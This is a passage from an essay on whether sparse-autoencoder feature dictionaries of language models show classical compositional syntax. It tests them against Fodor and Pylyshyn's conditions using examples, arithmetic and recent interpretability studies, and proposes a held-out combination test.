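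As Guarini notes, any two vectors that add up to a third are components of it, so no vector has a unique decomposition. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the activation vector (3, 4) with two active features, at strengths 3 and 4. A dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8) describes it with one, at strength 5. Both reconstruct the vector exactly. If a single dictionary contained all three directions, the sparsity penalty would favour the single feature, because its total activity is 5, compared with 7 for the pair. But whether a token of a symbol has occurred should not depend on which dictionary a researcher trained, so being a term in the sum cannot be enough for the strict reading.

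Guarini answers this objection on Smolensky's behalf by arguing that the right way to decompose a representation depends on the architecture that uses it. One can also ask why "Jack loves Jill" divides into "Jack", "loves" and "Jill" and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The classicist will say that the system can interpret spaces. Similarly, a tensor product network divides its vectors into fillers and roles because it is built to do so.

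This answer has yet to be shown to hold for a language model. Nobody chose the model's fillers and roles, and the dictionary is trained separately, so whatever corresponds to the spaces has to be found in the model's later layers. If those layers respond to (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately, and nothing in them treats (0.6, 0.8) as a unit, then the division into two parts belongs to the model. Strengthening a feature and seeing the output change, as researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is only a first step towards showing this, because a direction can affect the output even if the model never treats it as a separate item.

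A strict reader can find separate tokens of something in the vector's history, because each layer's contribution was a separate vector before it joined the residual stream, and Lormand allows parts that are spread out in time. However, those contributions come from attention heads and MLPs, and a single one may carry many features or only part of one, so this natural division of the sum differs from the dictionary's division into features.

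The liberal reading allows alternative decompositions, as long as some procedure reliably recovers the parts and the model uses them. Features face a different problem under this reading. Chalmers thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assumed that each concept is tied to a fixed place in the network. He agrees that if it were, concepts could combine only in an unstructured sum, which cannot record who loves whom. Tensor products and Pollack's networks avoid this because they represent John differently depending on his place in the structure.

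A dictionary reintroduces the assumption because it gives every feature one fixed direction. If a model represents John differently as lover and as beloved, the dictionary may list two features with no visible connection, or capture only what the two representations share. The activation vector could then have functional structure that its list of active features does not show. Even if the vector meets a liberal standard, the features may not, so any verdict has to specify whether it is about the vector or the features.

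The liberal reading also needs a safeguard, because otherwise almost anything would satisfy it. If we assign an arbitrary vector to each of the four unanalysed items stored by the earlier speaker (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb), a lookup table can "recover" a, R and b from those vectors. Chalmers guarded against this by testing on sentences he had left out of his second network's training. A procedure for recovering parts should likewise count only if it also works on combinations not used to fit it.

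### Strict and liberal pass marks

Both sets of marks keep the causal condition, because Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint was about causes and Aydede's more permissive definition also includes it. In the strict column, "active" means active in a division of the vector that matches how the model's later layers process it. In the liberal column, a "general procedure" is one that works on new combinations. A dictionary can pass with many unstructured features because, as Lormand observes, a language of thought does not require every symbol to be complex, although a single complex symbol among many simple ones would not be enough.

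| Condition | Strict pass | Liberal pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Atoms and compounds | Whenever a compound content occurs, separate features for its parts are active too. | A general procedure recovers the parts from the vector, even if a single feature stands for the whole. |
| 2. Reuse across roles | The same feature is active for Mary as lover and for Mary as beloved. | The vectors for Mary in the two roles differ, but one transformation relates them and does the same for other items. |
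| 3. Binding | Something active in the state links each filler feature to its role, and keeps two simultaneous propositions apart. | A general procedure returns the filler of any given role in either of two simultaneous propositions. |
| 4. Nesting | The features of an inner proposition stay active inside the outer one, and the same relation, or a functionally equivalent one, joins the parts at both levels. | The procedure that recovers an inner proposition from the whole also works on that proposition and recovers its parts. |
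| 5. Order | The active parts stand in a physical relation that records their order. | A general procedure recovers the order from the vector. |
| 6. Meaning and causation | Relinking the same active features to different roles makes the model act on the other thought. | Altering the encoded arrangement, with the recoverable parts unchanged, makes the model act on the other thought. |

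## Testing a plain set of active features

The simplest proposal is that features need no added syntax, because the set of active features is already a complex expression with those features as its parts. This works well for some content. Grindrod considers the view that the meaning of "king" combines features such as masculine, royal and leader. All three describe the same individual, so their order and grouping make no difference. The set becomes ambiguous when a state describes two individuals. The features masculine, feminine, royal and doctor fit a king and a female doctor, but they fit a queen and a male doctor equally well.

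### What addition loses

Addition ignores the order of its terms, as the case of John and Mary showed. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. The sum of the two animals' vectors is similar to each of them, so it represents the scene reasonably well, but it is the same whichever animal is perched on the other. Adding a third feature for perching doesn't help. If the directions for duck, perching and capybara are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sum is (1, 1, 1) for both scenes. Other directions would give a different sum, but it would still be the same for both scenes.

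Zhang and McCoy make the same point with numbers. A "bag-of-numbers" is the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. They also trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector, to reverse sequences of six numbers. Six different numbers can be arranged in 720 orders, all with the same bag. The trained networks made no errors, so their vectors must have encoded the order. An unweighted list of the items a vector represents therefore leaves out order that the vector itself can encode.

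Unmarked features do well on one of the six conditions, reuse, because a single feature for John serves whether he is the lover or the beloved. They fail on binding, nesting and order. They also fail on meaning, because two different thoughts can have the same parts, with no arrangement to tell them apart. If any name can fill any place, this ambiguity grows quickly. The features for one verb and two names fit two thoughts, those for two verbs and four names fit 4! = 24 pairs of clauses, and those for three verbs and six names fit 6! = 720 sets of three clauses.

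### Writing the roles into the features

An obvious fix is to give each name a different feature for each role, so that "John loves Mary" becomes {+John-subject; +loves; +Mary-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn found this idea in work by the connectionist Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues. As Fodor and Pylyshyn understood the proposal, sets and subsets would replace wholes and constituents, and primitive features would replace the relations that give a constituent its role.

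Against the first part, Fodor and Pylyshyn object that many subsets are not constituents. The three features form seven non-empty subsets. Five of these correspond to constituents of the sentence: the three single words, the verb phrase "loves Mary" and the sentence itself. The other two, {+John-subject; +loves} and {+John-subject; +Mary-object}, do not. This objection is not decisive by itself, because a defender could add a rule that a verb and an object form a constituent, and a classical system needs rules of grammar too. But the rule has to pick out the right object for each verb, and it cannot do this from the set when a state carries two clauses.

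Their objection to the second part shows why. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates six features: +John-agent, +loves, +Mary-patient, +Bill-agent, +hates and +Sally-patient. Three other sentences activate the same six:

- John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.
- John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally.
- John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary.

The feature +Mary-patient indicates that someone does something to Mary, but not whether that person loves or hates her. If n clauses have different verbs, there are n! ways to match agents to verbs and, independently, n! ways to match patients to verbs. One set of role-marked features therefore fits (n!)² assignments, which is 4 for two clauses, 36 for three and 576 for four. Role-marking cuts the 24 readings of two clauses to 4, but it removes the ambiguity completely only when there is a single clause. A clause inside another clause is also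 ambiguous. {+Bill-agent; +thinks; +John-agent; +loves; +Mary-patient} fits both "Bill thinks that John loves Mary" and "John thinks that Bill loves Mary".

Role-marked features were proposed in the 1980s, and there is now good evidence that dictionary learning can find them. Zhang and McCoy trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." For each concept, such as "actor as subject", they measured how often the matching feature was more active on a sentence that contained the concept than on one that did not. In three language models, autoencoders that received no information about these concepts scored between 94 and 98 per cent. But every sentence had just one clause, and a set of role-marked features is unambiguous only in that case, so the experiment could not show whether the features would pass the two-clause test.

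### The number of features required

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that richer features could distinguish the four sentences. John's feature could represent him as the agent who loves Mary, and Bill's could represent him as the agent who hates Sally. The difficulty is the number of features this would require. The table shows how that number grows in a small language with 1,000 names and 100 verbs as each feature includes more of the sentence.

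| What one feature stands for | Features needed | Two thoughts with the same active set |
|---|---|---|
| A name or a verb | 1,100 | "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| A name in a role, or a verb | 2,100 | "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" |
| A name in a role for one verb, such as John as the agent of loving | 200,000 | "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary" |
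| A whole proposition | 10⁸ | "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" |
| Two propositions joined by "because" | 10¹⁶ | One "because" sentence given as the reason for another, and the reverse |

The verb-specific features in the third row are enough for Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example, and fail only when two clauses share a verb. To separate those clauses, each feature must specify an agent, verb and patient together. Each feature then stands for a whole proposition, so covering every proposition takes 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, features.

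Even features for whole propositions are not enough to represent how the propositions are related, as Fodor and Pylyshyn note in a footnote. A set of propositions can represent "and", since "P and Q" means the same as "Q and P", but it cannot represent "because", since "P because Q" and "Q because P" differ in meaning. If we add a feature for "because", the two sentences in the fourth row still have the same three active features. A separate feature for every ordered pair of propositions would distinguish them, but this would require 10⁸ × 10⁸ features, and Fodor and Pylyshyn presume that nobody would want primitives of this kind.

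*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders for three families of open models, with between ten thousand and a hundred thousand features, of which hundreds are active at once. A dictionary with a feature for each of the table's 10⁸ propositions would have to be at least a thousand times larger. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, about a third of the number needed, so size alone does not rule out whole-proposition features for a language this small. The 10¹⁶ "because" features are about 300 million times as many as that dictionary has, and real languages are far richer. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁷.

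The amount of training data is another limit. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors. Spread evenly, these would give 80 examples for each of the 10⁸ propositions, but less than one example for every million "because" features. Wattenberg and Viégas expect this problem to arise with combinations much smaller than whole sentences. Features for "inspiring" and for "architecture" might be common enough for an autoencoder to find, while "inspiring architecture" might be too rare. They also show that a network could produce this many combinations by multiplying vectors. With m basic features, this gives m² possible combined directions, which the network can compute as needed without storing any of them. In that case, the number of combinations makes it hard to list the directions in a dictionary, but it isn't evidence that the network lacks structure.

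These totals also assume that a feature can identify its clause only by specifying the other items in it. Numbering the clauses takes far fewer features. One feature could stand for John as the agent of clause 1, another for John as the agent of clause 2, and so on. Each clause needs its own 2,100 features, so ten clauses need 21,000. Another 90 features can record which clause is the reason for which. This vocabulary would fit into an ordinary dictionary, and it would pass both the two-clause test and the test with "because". Zhang and McCoy judge that a separate concept for each combination of word and syntactic slot would make a "hopelessly large" number. That seems too pessimistic if the slots are limited, since 50,000 words, three roles and ten clauses make 1.5 million combinations. But they are right if the slots are positions in a sentence tree with no fixed depth, because each extra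 level of two-way branching doubles the number of positions.

For sentences of moderate length, the explosion of primitives is therefore a weaker objection to features than it first appears. The lack of reuse is a more serious one. With numbered clauses, John has twenty features, one for each combination of role and clause. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that, as primitives, +John-agent has no more to do with +John-patient than with has-a-handle. A system could have nineteen of John's features and lack the twentieth, so any systematicity it showed would be a coincidence. It would also need duplicate processes for different clauses, since a process that responds to the features of clause 1 would not respond to those of clause 2. An eleventh clause would require thousands of new primitives, whereas a classical system could form it from the symbols it already had. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the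 only good alternative is to give the features a combinatorial syntax, which would concede the classical view of representation.

### Strength as a record of structure

This treats features as either on or off, but an active set also includes their strengths, so the same features at different strengths make a different set. Suppose the upper animal always has strength 2, and the lower animal and perching each have strength 1. If we list the strengths in the order duck, perching, capybara, the duck on the capybara is (2, 1, 1) and the capybara on the duck is (1, 1, 2).

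Strengths could also indicate which clause a role-marked feature belongs to. Features in the first clause could have strength 1 and those in the second strength 2. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then have +Mary-patient at 1 and +Sally-patient at 2, and the strengths would be reversed in "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A feature in both clauses would have strength 3, as +John-agent would in "John loves Mary and John hates Sally". A third clause would need strength 4, so that each combination of clauses still had its own total. With n clauses, every feature needs 2ⁿ distinguishable levels, including zero, which means 8 for three clauses and 1,024 for ten.

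Graded activation could in principle represent binding and order in short sentences without a new set of features for each clause. For example, the clause with the more active features could by convention be the reason in a "because" sentence. Nesting would be much harder, because a single activation value would have to encode an item's place at every level of the structure.

In practice, strengths already vary for other reasons. The four main features at "growing" had very different strengths, although all of them described one word. The autoencoder also distorts strengths, especially those of weak features, where this code is most fragile. For a single active feature of true strength s, the standard training objective is (s − f)² + αf, where f is the strength the autoencoder assigns. This is smallest at f = s − α/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With α at 2, a feature of true strength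 2 comes out at 1, and a feature of true strength 1 disappears. Newer designs also discard weak activity. *Language Defaults Before Content* explains that the autoencoders for Google's Gemma models set any activation below a learned threshold to zero, and those for Qwen and Llama keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Under any of these methods, the autoencoder's description could omit the weakest clause even though the model still represents it.

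To test whether a model uses strengths in this way, a researcher could look for a rule that predicts who loves whom from the strengths of the features, confirm it on new names and verbs, and then swap the strengths of two features to see whether the model's answer changes to match. A positive result would show real structure, because having the same strength would be a physical relation that joins the parts of a clause. The fact that features are graded is not evidence for or against such structure, because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, classical systems can use continuous quantities too, for example to decide which of several rules to apply.

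### Geometry and token position

Another reply is that feature directions, unlike bare labels, have definite angles and distances between them. If a single transformation turned every agent direction into the matching patient direction, +John-agent and +John-patient would be related, and Zhang and McCoy report some evidence of shared structure between roles. Such a relation could rescue reuse on the liberal reading, but it would have to be more specific than closeness. When Smolensky observed that vectors can be near or far apart, Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that almost any theory supplies distances between representations. In a classical theory, the distance might be the number of steps needed to derive one expression from another, so a theory has to supply the right distances rather than just any distances.

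Geometry cannot supply binding, though, because the angles between a dictionary's directions are the same for every input. If two sentences activate the same features at the same strengths, the relations among their active features are also the same, and so is the reconstructed vector. The four sentences about John, Mary, Bill and Sally therefore remain indistinguishable however the agent and patient directions are arranged. Geometry cannot represent nesting or order for the same reason.

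The remaining reply is that each token position has its own active set, so the description of a sentence is a sequence of sets that preserves word order. This could satisfy the condition on order, and the condition on binding as well if each clause's features stayed at that clause's positions. But word order does not determine role, since the beloved comes first in "Mary is loved by John". The description would also have to link the positions that belong together and group clauses inside larger clauses, which a sequence of separate sets does not do. Earlier positions also do not change what the set at the full stop can express. If the model has gathered both clauses into the vector at that position, a plain set of role-marked features still leaves four possible answers to who loves whom and who hates whom.

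## Checking whether features are atoms or ready-made compounds

The tests so far rely on the assumption that a feature labelled "John" or "loves" stands for one reusable item. A dictionary could instead list "red triangle" as a single entry. One advantage is that the active set {red triangle, blue square} shows which colour goes with which shape, while {red, triangle, blue, square} does not. But if the features for red and triangle are inactive whenever the compound is active, a red triangle and a red square share no features, and the description fails the conditions on compounds and reuse. Dictionary learning can produce compound features even when the network represents colour and shape separately, so a compound in the dictionary is only weak evidence of a compound in the model.

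### Why sparsity can favour a compound

Suppose a network represents red and triangle by perpendicular unit vectors r and t, so that a red triangle gives x = r + t. A dictionary with both directions reconstructs x from two features at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A dictionary with the compound direction (r + t)/√2 needs only one feature, at strength √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions are exact, so only the sparsity penalty differs. With a penalty weight α of 0.2, the loss is 0.40 for the two features and 0.28 for the compound. (If the autoencoder shrinks the strengths to minimise its loss, the figures become 0.38 and 0.27.) An autoencoder that limits the number of active features has a similar bias towards the compound, which uses one active feature instead of two.

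The compound's effect on other inputs depends on what else the dictionary contains. The table gives the total activity each dictionary needs for an exact reconstruction.

| Dictionary | Red triangle | Red, not a triangle | Triangle, not red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red", "triangle" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "red", "red triangle" | 1.41 | 1 | impossible |
| "red", "triangle", "red triangle" | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

If every triangle in the data is red, the second dictionary has a lower penalty than the first, and its "red" feature is active on all red things except triangles. Researchers call this feature absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives the example of an autoencoder that learns "dog" and "animal except dog" instead of "dog" and "animal". The third dictionary never has a higher penalty than the first, so the penalty favours a compound whenever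 the dictionary has a spare entry.

A related effect is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting only divides a category into finer ones, whereas a compound feature combines two concepts that could each occur without the other.

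### Toy networks with known features

In a toy network, experimenters can compare a dictionary with the true features. One such network stored four features in two dimensions. Two alternatives, which we can call colours, lay at opposite ends of one axis, and two others, which we can call shapes, lay at opposite ends of the other. Every input had one colour and one shape. When the colour and shape always had equal strength, the autoencoders mostly learned diagonal directions, each standing for a colour-shape pair, and only one of five learned any true feature. Critics replied that all the inputs lay on the diagonals in this case, so nothing in the data identified the original axes as the real ones.

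The autoencoders learned compounds even more consistently when the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The penalty can explain this too, because the diagonals have a lower total activity on average. For strengths a and b, the total is a + b for the true features, which averages 1, and √2 times the larger strength for the diagonals, which averages 0.94. In another version, three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. If the layout stayed the same, the averages would be 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty would favour the true features. The autoencoders found the true features more often in this version, but still not reliably, which suggests that training can miss the atoms even when the objective favours them.

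Plascencia found a different failure in a larger artificial dataset with 256 true features in 64 dimensions. Some features came in pairs, and the second member of a pair was never active without the first. In theory, the best dictionary for a single such pair has one direction for the first feature and one for the combination, like "red" and "red triangle" in the table. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders by a fixed protocol and 3,300 more by a faster method. None recovered all the features, and none contained a direction that met the definition of a two-feature compound. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in the 200 main runs, but the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest match in the dictionary, where 1 would mean the same direction. The density of active features was also 10 to 28 times higher in the learned codes than in the true codes.

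The experiment used a basic type of autoencoder and one random set of true directions, with about eight features active at a time, so other settings may give better results. It didn't involve a language model, so it can show only how the method behaves. It shows that a dictionary can reconstruct its data almost perfectly and still get nearly all the parts wrong.

### Taking dictionary entries apart

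Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check against, so researchers compare dictionaries with one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and used two more for Gemma 2 2B. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Features that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that made it worse duplicated something already there. Some of these duplicates closely resembled several features of the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

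Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to test whether each direction was a sparse sum of simpler ones. The feature for Einstein broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The simpler directions resembled features from smaller dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues conclude that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic.

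This is good evidence about the dictionary, but it cannot show that the model treats "scientist" and "Germany" as separate parts of its representation of Einstein, because the second autoencoder received only a list of directions. "Scientist" and "Germany" are also the wrong kind of parts for a syntax. Being a scientist is a fact about Einstein, as having a handle is a fact about cups, and Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished such facts from constituents. "Blue" and "square" are better candidates for constituents, because "blue square" gets its meaning from them.

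Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for combinations within the active set instead. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, they found clusters of features that were active together more often than expected by chance. One cluster, active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, had a central feature that was active in every case and others for "one of", "some of" and "all of". For "many of", the "some of" feature was stronger than the "all of" feature, and for "almost all of", the "all of" feature was stronger. Here the parts stay active and keep roughly the same meaning, and their relative strengths determine the meaning of the whole. But only one quantity is involved, so the set does not have to record what belongs to what.

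The clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew. Clarke and colleagues suggest that finer features can be active more independently of one another. Alternatively, larger dictionaries may replace common combinations with compounds, which would also shrink the clusters. One result from Clarke and colleagues fits this second explanation. A similar "of" cluster formed more distinct categories, with less sign of combination, in a dictionary with about 22 active features per token than in the usual one, which has about 80. The same model can therefore appear more or less compositional depending on how sparse the experimenter makes the code.

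### A case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries bring us closer to atoms. They assume that a model's representation is an exact sum of directions from a list of M features, with at most K active at once, and that the inputs include a rich enough range of feature combinations. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the same representations with fewer active features, and that one with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K active features.

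They give the example of someone with a tree beside the pavement outside their window, who might save words by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, that person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so they would have as many words as before and their descriptions would be longer. Compounds are therefore useful when their parts rarely occur separately. Suppose, in the earlier notation, that a dictionary has room for only two entries and all the inputs are red. The pair "red triangle" and "no triangle" has a lower average activity than "red" and "triangle" only if more than 71 per cent of the inputs are triangles.

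Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every atom recovers the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary recovers more. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73 per cent of directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a close match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries learned from different datasets, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

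The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. One such feature, for text beginning with "a", became less accurate as the dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest ones. The drop in accuracy disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, so it may have come mainly from too tight a sparsity limit.

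The results of Peng and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues break features of large dictionaries down into features of small ones, and conclude that the large dictionaries contain compounds. Peng and colleagues instead break features of small dictionaries down into features of the largest one, and conclude that the compounds, which they call molecules, are in the small dictionaries. For example, a feature in a small dictionary responded both to mathematical transforms and to the Transformers film franchise, while the largest dictionary had a separate feature for each. But each group judges one dictionary by another, so neither result shows which of the two, if either, matches the parts the model uses.

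The persistent features are still evidence against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, because arbitrary directions would not keep reappearing. However, a common compound could persist just as an atom could. The theorem requires small groups of directions to be independent, which excludes a dictionary containing "red", "triangle" and their exact sum. Training an autoencoder does not enforce this requirement, and the penalty favours a dictionary that violates it in this way. The results also come from vectors for whole texts, so they may not hold for the active set at a single token position.

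### Whether the parts stay active

A more direct test is to add a word to a phrase and see whether the features for the original word remain. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) first ran a version of this test on synthetic vectors built from 70 known features. In sufficiently wide dictionaries, the active set for two features together was close to the union of their separate active sets. So autoencoders can keep the parts of a combination active, at least in artificial data.

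The next test used real activations from the Gemma 3 models. Each of 200 series started with a sentence such as "This is a shovel." and added up to five adjectives before the noun, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the features originally active at the noun became inactive, and the losses grew as more adjectives were added. Most of these features should have stayed active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

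Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" feature would replace "shovel", is the main cause of the loss, because they found similar trends in autoencoders designed to reduce absorption. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in earlier layers, so the model may already have used them by then. The loss rate also counts every feature at the noun, including any that respond to grammar or to the preceding word, which could reasonably change when an adjective appears. The experiment therefore shows that an adjective does not simply add features to the active set, but it does not show that the shovel feature itself disappears. A stricter version would identify that feature in advance and follow it alone.

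*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) derives a limit on how many features can be added together before errors from interference dominate. Interference gives small values to features that should be inactive. Positive and negative errors can average out, but ReLU removes the negative ones. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 average 0 before ReLU and 0.05 after it. Zhou tested features from Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects. The breakdown came earlier than it would for random directions. This result deserves little weight, because the paper is a single-author preprint whose main text gives few details of the experiment. Its steering tests also add features artificially, so they could not show how the model represents a red cube in an actual input image.

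### When a new combination exposes the dictionary

If red always occurs with triangles in the training data, using a "red triangle" feature in place of a "red" feature causes no visible error until a red square appears. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. In the simplest version, the training data paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test data paired concept 1 with concept 3.

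Sparse autoencoders did badly on the new combinations. An autoencoder learns a dictionary and works out which features are active, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these two jobs to find the cause. They replaced the encoder, which does the second job, with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each vector individually. A classifier using FISTA's codes was right about 97 per cent of the time on new combinations when FISTA had the true dictionary, but FISTA did not do meaningfully better than the encoder when it had the autoencoder's dictionary. So although the encoder also made errors, the main fault was in the dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong.

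An older method of dictionary learning did better with up to 500 concepts, with 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations compared with 83 per cent for a classifier applied directly to the activations. But with 10,000 concepts, it recovered the true features poorly. These experiments show that a dictionary can obscure reusable parts that exist, but not whether a language model has such parts, since the experimenters built them into the data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but only on ordinary text classification, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

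### Combining a country with a relation

The best evidence that feature descriptions capture reusable parts of a model comes from an intervention. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activity rose and fell together across a prompt. Some of the resulting groups corresponded to a country, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". The leading group for China was the same whether the prompt was about China's capital or its currency.

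They then gave the model a question about China, switched off the groups for China and for the relation in the question, and strengthened the groups for Nigeria and "language". The model output "English", Nigeria's official language. They ran similar tests on translating words and on transforming verbs, for example into the past tense. The table shows how often the model produced the predicted answer.

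| Task | Only the item changed | Only the relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

This is evidence about the model as well as the dictionary, because the experimenters changed the model's internal state and its output changed as predicted. The model must have used the two groups together, because "English" is not simply a word associated with Nigeria or with languages in general. For country facts, changing both groups succeeded about as often as one would expect if the two changes worked independently, since 96 per cent of 93 per cent is 89 per cent. The results were much worse for verbs, where changing both succeeded 79 per cent of the time for giving a verb's first letter but never for antonyms or the past tense.

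The parts in this experiment are groups of features spread over many layers, and single features captured the countries and relations less completely, so the result does not show that individual dictionary entries are atoms. The experiment also did not test new combinations. Deng and colleagues defined the Nigeria group as whatever was common to the prompts about Nigeria's capital, currency and language, so the combination they tested had helped to define its own parts. Leaving out the language prompt when defining the parts could fix this. The result supports reuse, but it does not test binding, because a country and a relation can combine in only one way and the model did not have to keep track of which was which.

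### A held-out combination test

These studies suggest a procedure for checking whether a feature description has reusable parts.

1. Choose two kinds of item that combine freely, such as ten colours and ten shapes, and hold out 20 of the 100 combinations. Remove the held-out phrases from the text used to train the dictionary, but make sure that every colour and every shape still appears in other combinations.
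2. Using only the remaining combinations and the words on their own, choose one feature for each colour and each shape. Fix these choices, and the strength that counts as active, before looking at the held-out phrases.
3. Measure how often both chosen features are active on familiar combinations and on held-out ones. Also look for features that are active on one particular combination but not on its parts elsewhere.
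4. Replace the encoder with a search for the best code for each vector, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did. If the missing parts return, the encoder was at fault.
5. Repeat everything with at least one other dictionary size, sparsity level and random seed. Peng and colleagues note that autoencoders that differ only in their seed learn different features. Their criterion for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, is a reasonable starting point.
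6. Change one part and leave the other alone, for example by weakening "red" and strengthening "blue", and check that the model now treats a red triangle as a blue one. Include held-out combinations.

The third step has four possible outcomes.

| Parts active on familiar combinations | Parts active on held-out combinations | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The dictionary has reusable features for the parts. |
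| No | Yes | The dictionary has learned compounds for the combinations it saw in training. |
| Yes | No | The features depend on the particular combinations in the training data. |
| No | No | The chosen features were never general, or the model itself represents the combinations differently from their parts. |

If the parts disappear only from the familiar combinations, and the two sets of phrases are otherwise alike, the dictionary is responsible, because the language model is the same for both sets and only the dictionary's training treated them differently. A larger dictionary may make the problem worse because it has room for more compounds, and autoencoders built to model combination may reduce it.

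The language model has probably read about red triangles many times, even if the phrase is held out of the dictionary's training. Testing whether the model itself can combine parts in a new way therefore requires combinations that the model's training text is unlikely to contain, such as invented names in ordinary sentences. Names also allow a harder test than colours and shapes, because the same name can be the subject of one sentence and the object of another. If the feature for a name is active in one role but not in the other, the dictionary may contain echo features, which are distinct directions for one concept in different roles.

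## Testing for role-filler binding within one activation vector

Echo features should appear if a model stores John in one form as an agent and in another as a patient. This would be useful because a sum of two vectors transformed by role can record who loves whom within one activation vector, which a plain sum cannot do. Several schemes work this way, but they differ in how many directions a dictionary would find and in what happens when a sentence has two clauses.

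### Binding with matrices

In matrix binding, a network multiplies the agent's vector x by one fixed matrix and the patient's vector y by another, then adds the results:

r = Ax + By

"John loves Mary" gives A·John + B·Mary, and "Mary loves John" gives A·Mary + B·John. If A and B were the same matrix, both sentences would give A·(John + Mary), and the order would be lost again. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if A and B are unrelated rotations of a high-dimensional space, A·John and B·John will be nearly at right angles. A later part of the network can then detect John as agent by taking the inner product of r with A·John. Interference increases, however, because the space has to hold twice as many directions.

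The number of echo features follows from the equation. Suppose the model has m concepts with directions v₁ to vₘ, and that x and y are sparse sums of them, x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bᵢvᵢ. Substituting these into the equation gives

r = Σ aᵢ(Avᵢ) + Σ bᵢ(Bvᵢ)

This is a sparse sum of fixed directions, which is what a sparse autoencoder is trained to find, but the directions are drawn from a set of 2m instead of m. A capable autoencoder with enough training examples should therefore learn Av₁ to Avₘ and Bv₁ to Bvₘ. With 1,000 names, the dictionary has 2,000 entries, two of them for John. Nothing in the training objective links John's two entries. A third role would add another 1,000 entries to the dictionary.

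Transformers could do something similar, because an attention head multiplies the information it copies by a fixed matrix. If one head copies the subject to the full stop's position and another copies the object there, the two arrive in different forms. Real heads don't match the equation exactly, because each can carry only part of a vector and the network also contains nonlinear steps. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether echo features occur in practice. They mention an autoencoder trained on attention outputs that seemed to find many features for predicted next tokens, which could be echoes of the features for the tokens themselves.

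Echo features would be easy to miss. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the circle of weekdays by grouping dictionary directions that lie close together. This method would separate John as agent from John as patient, because their directions are nearly at right angles.

### Tensor products and their compression

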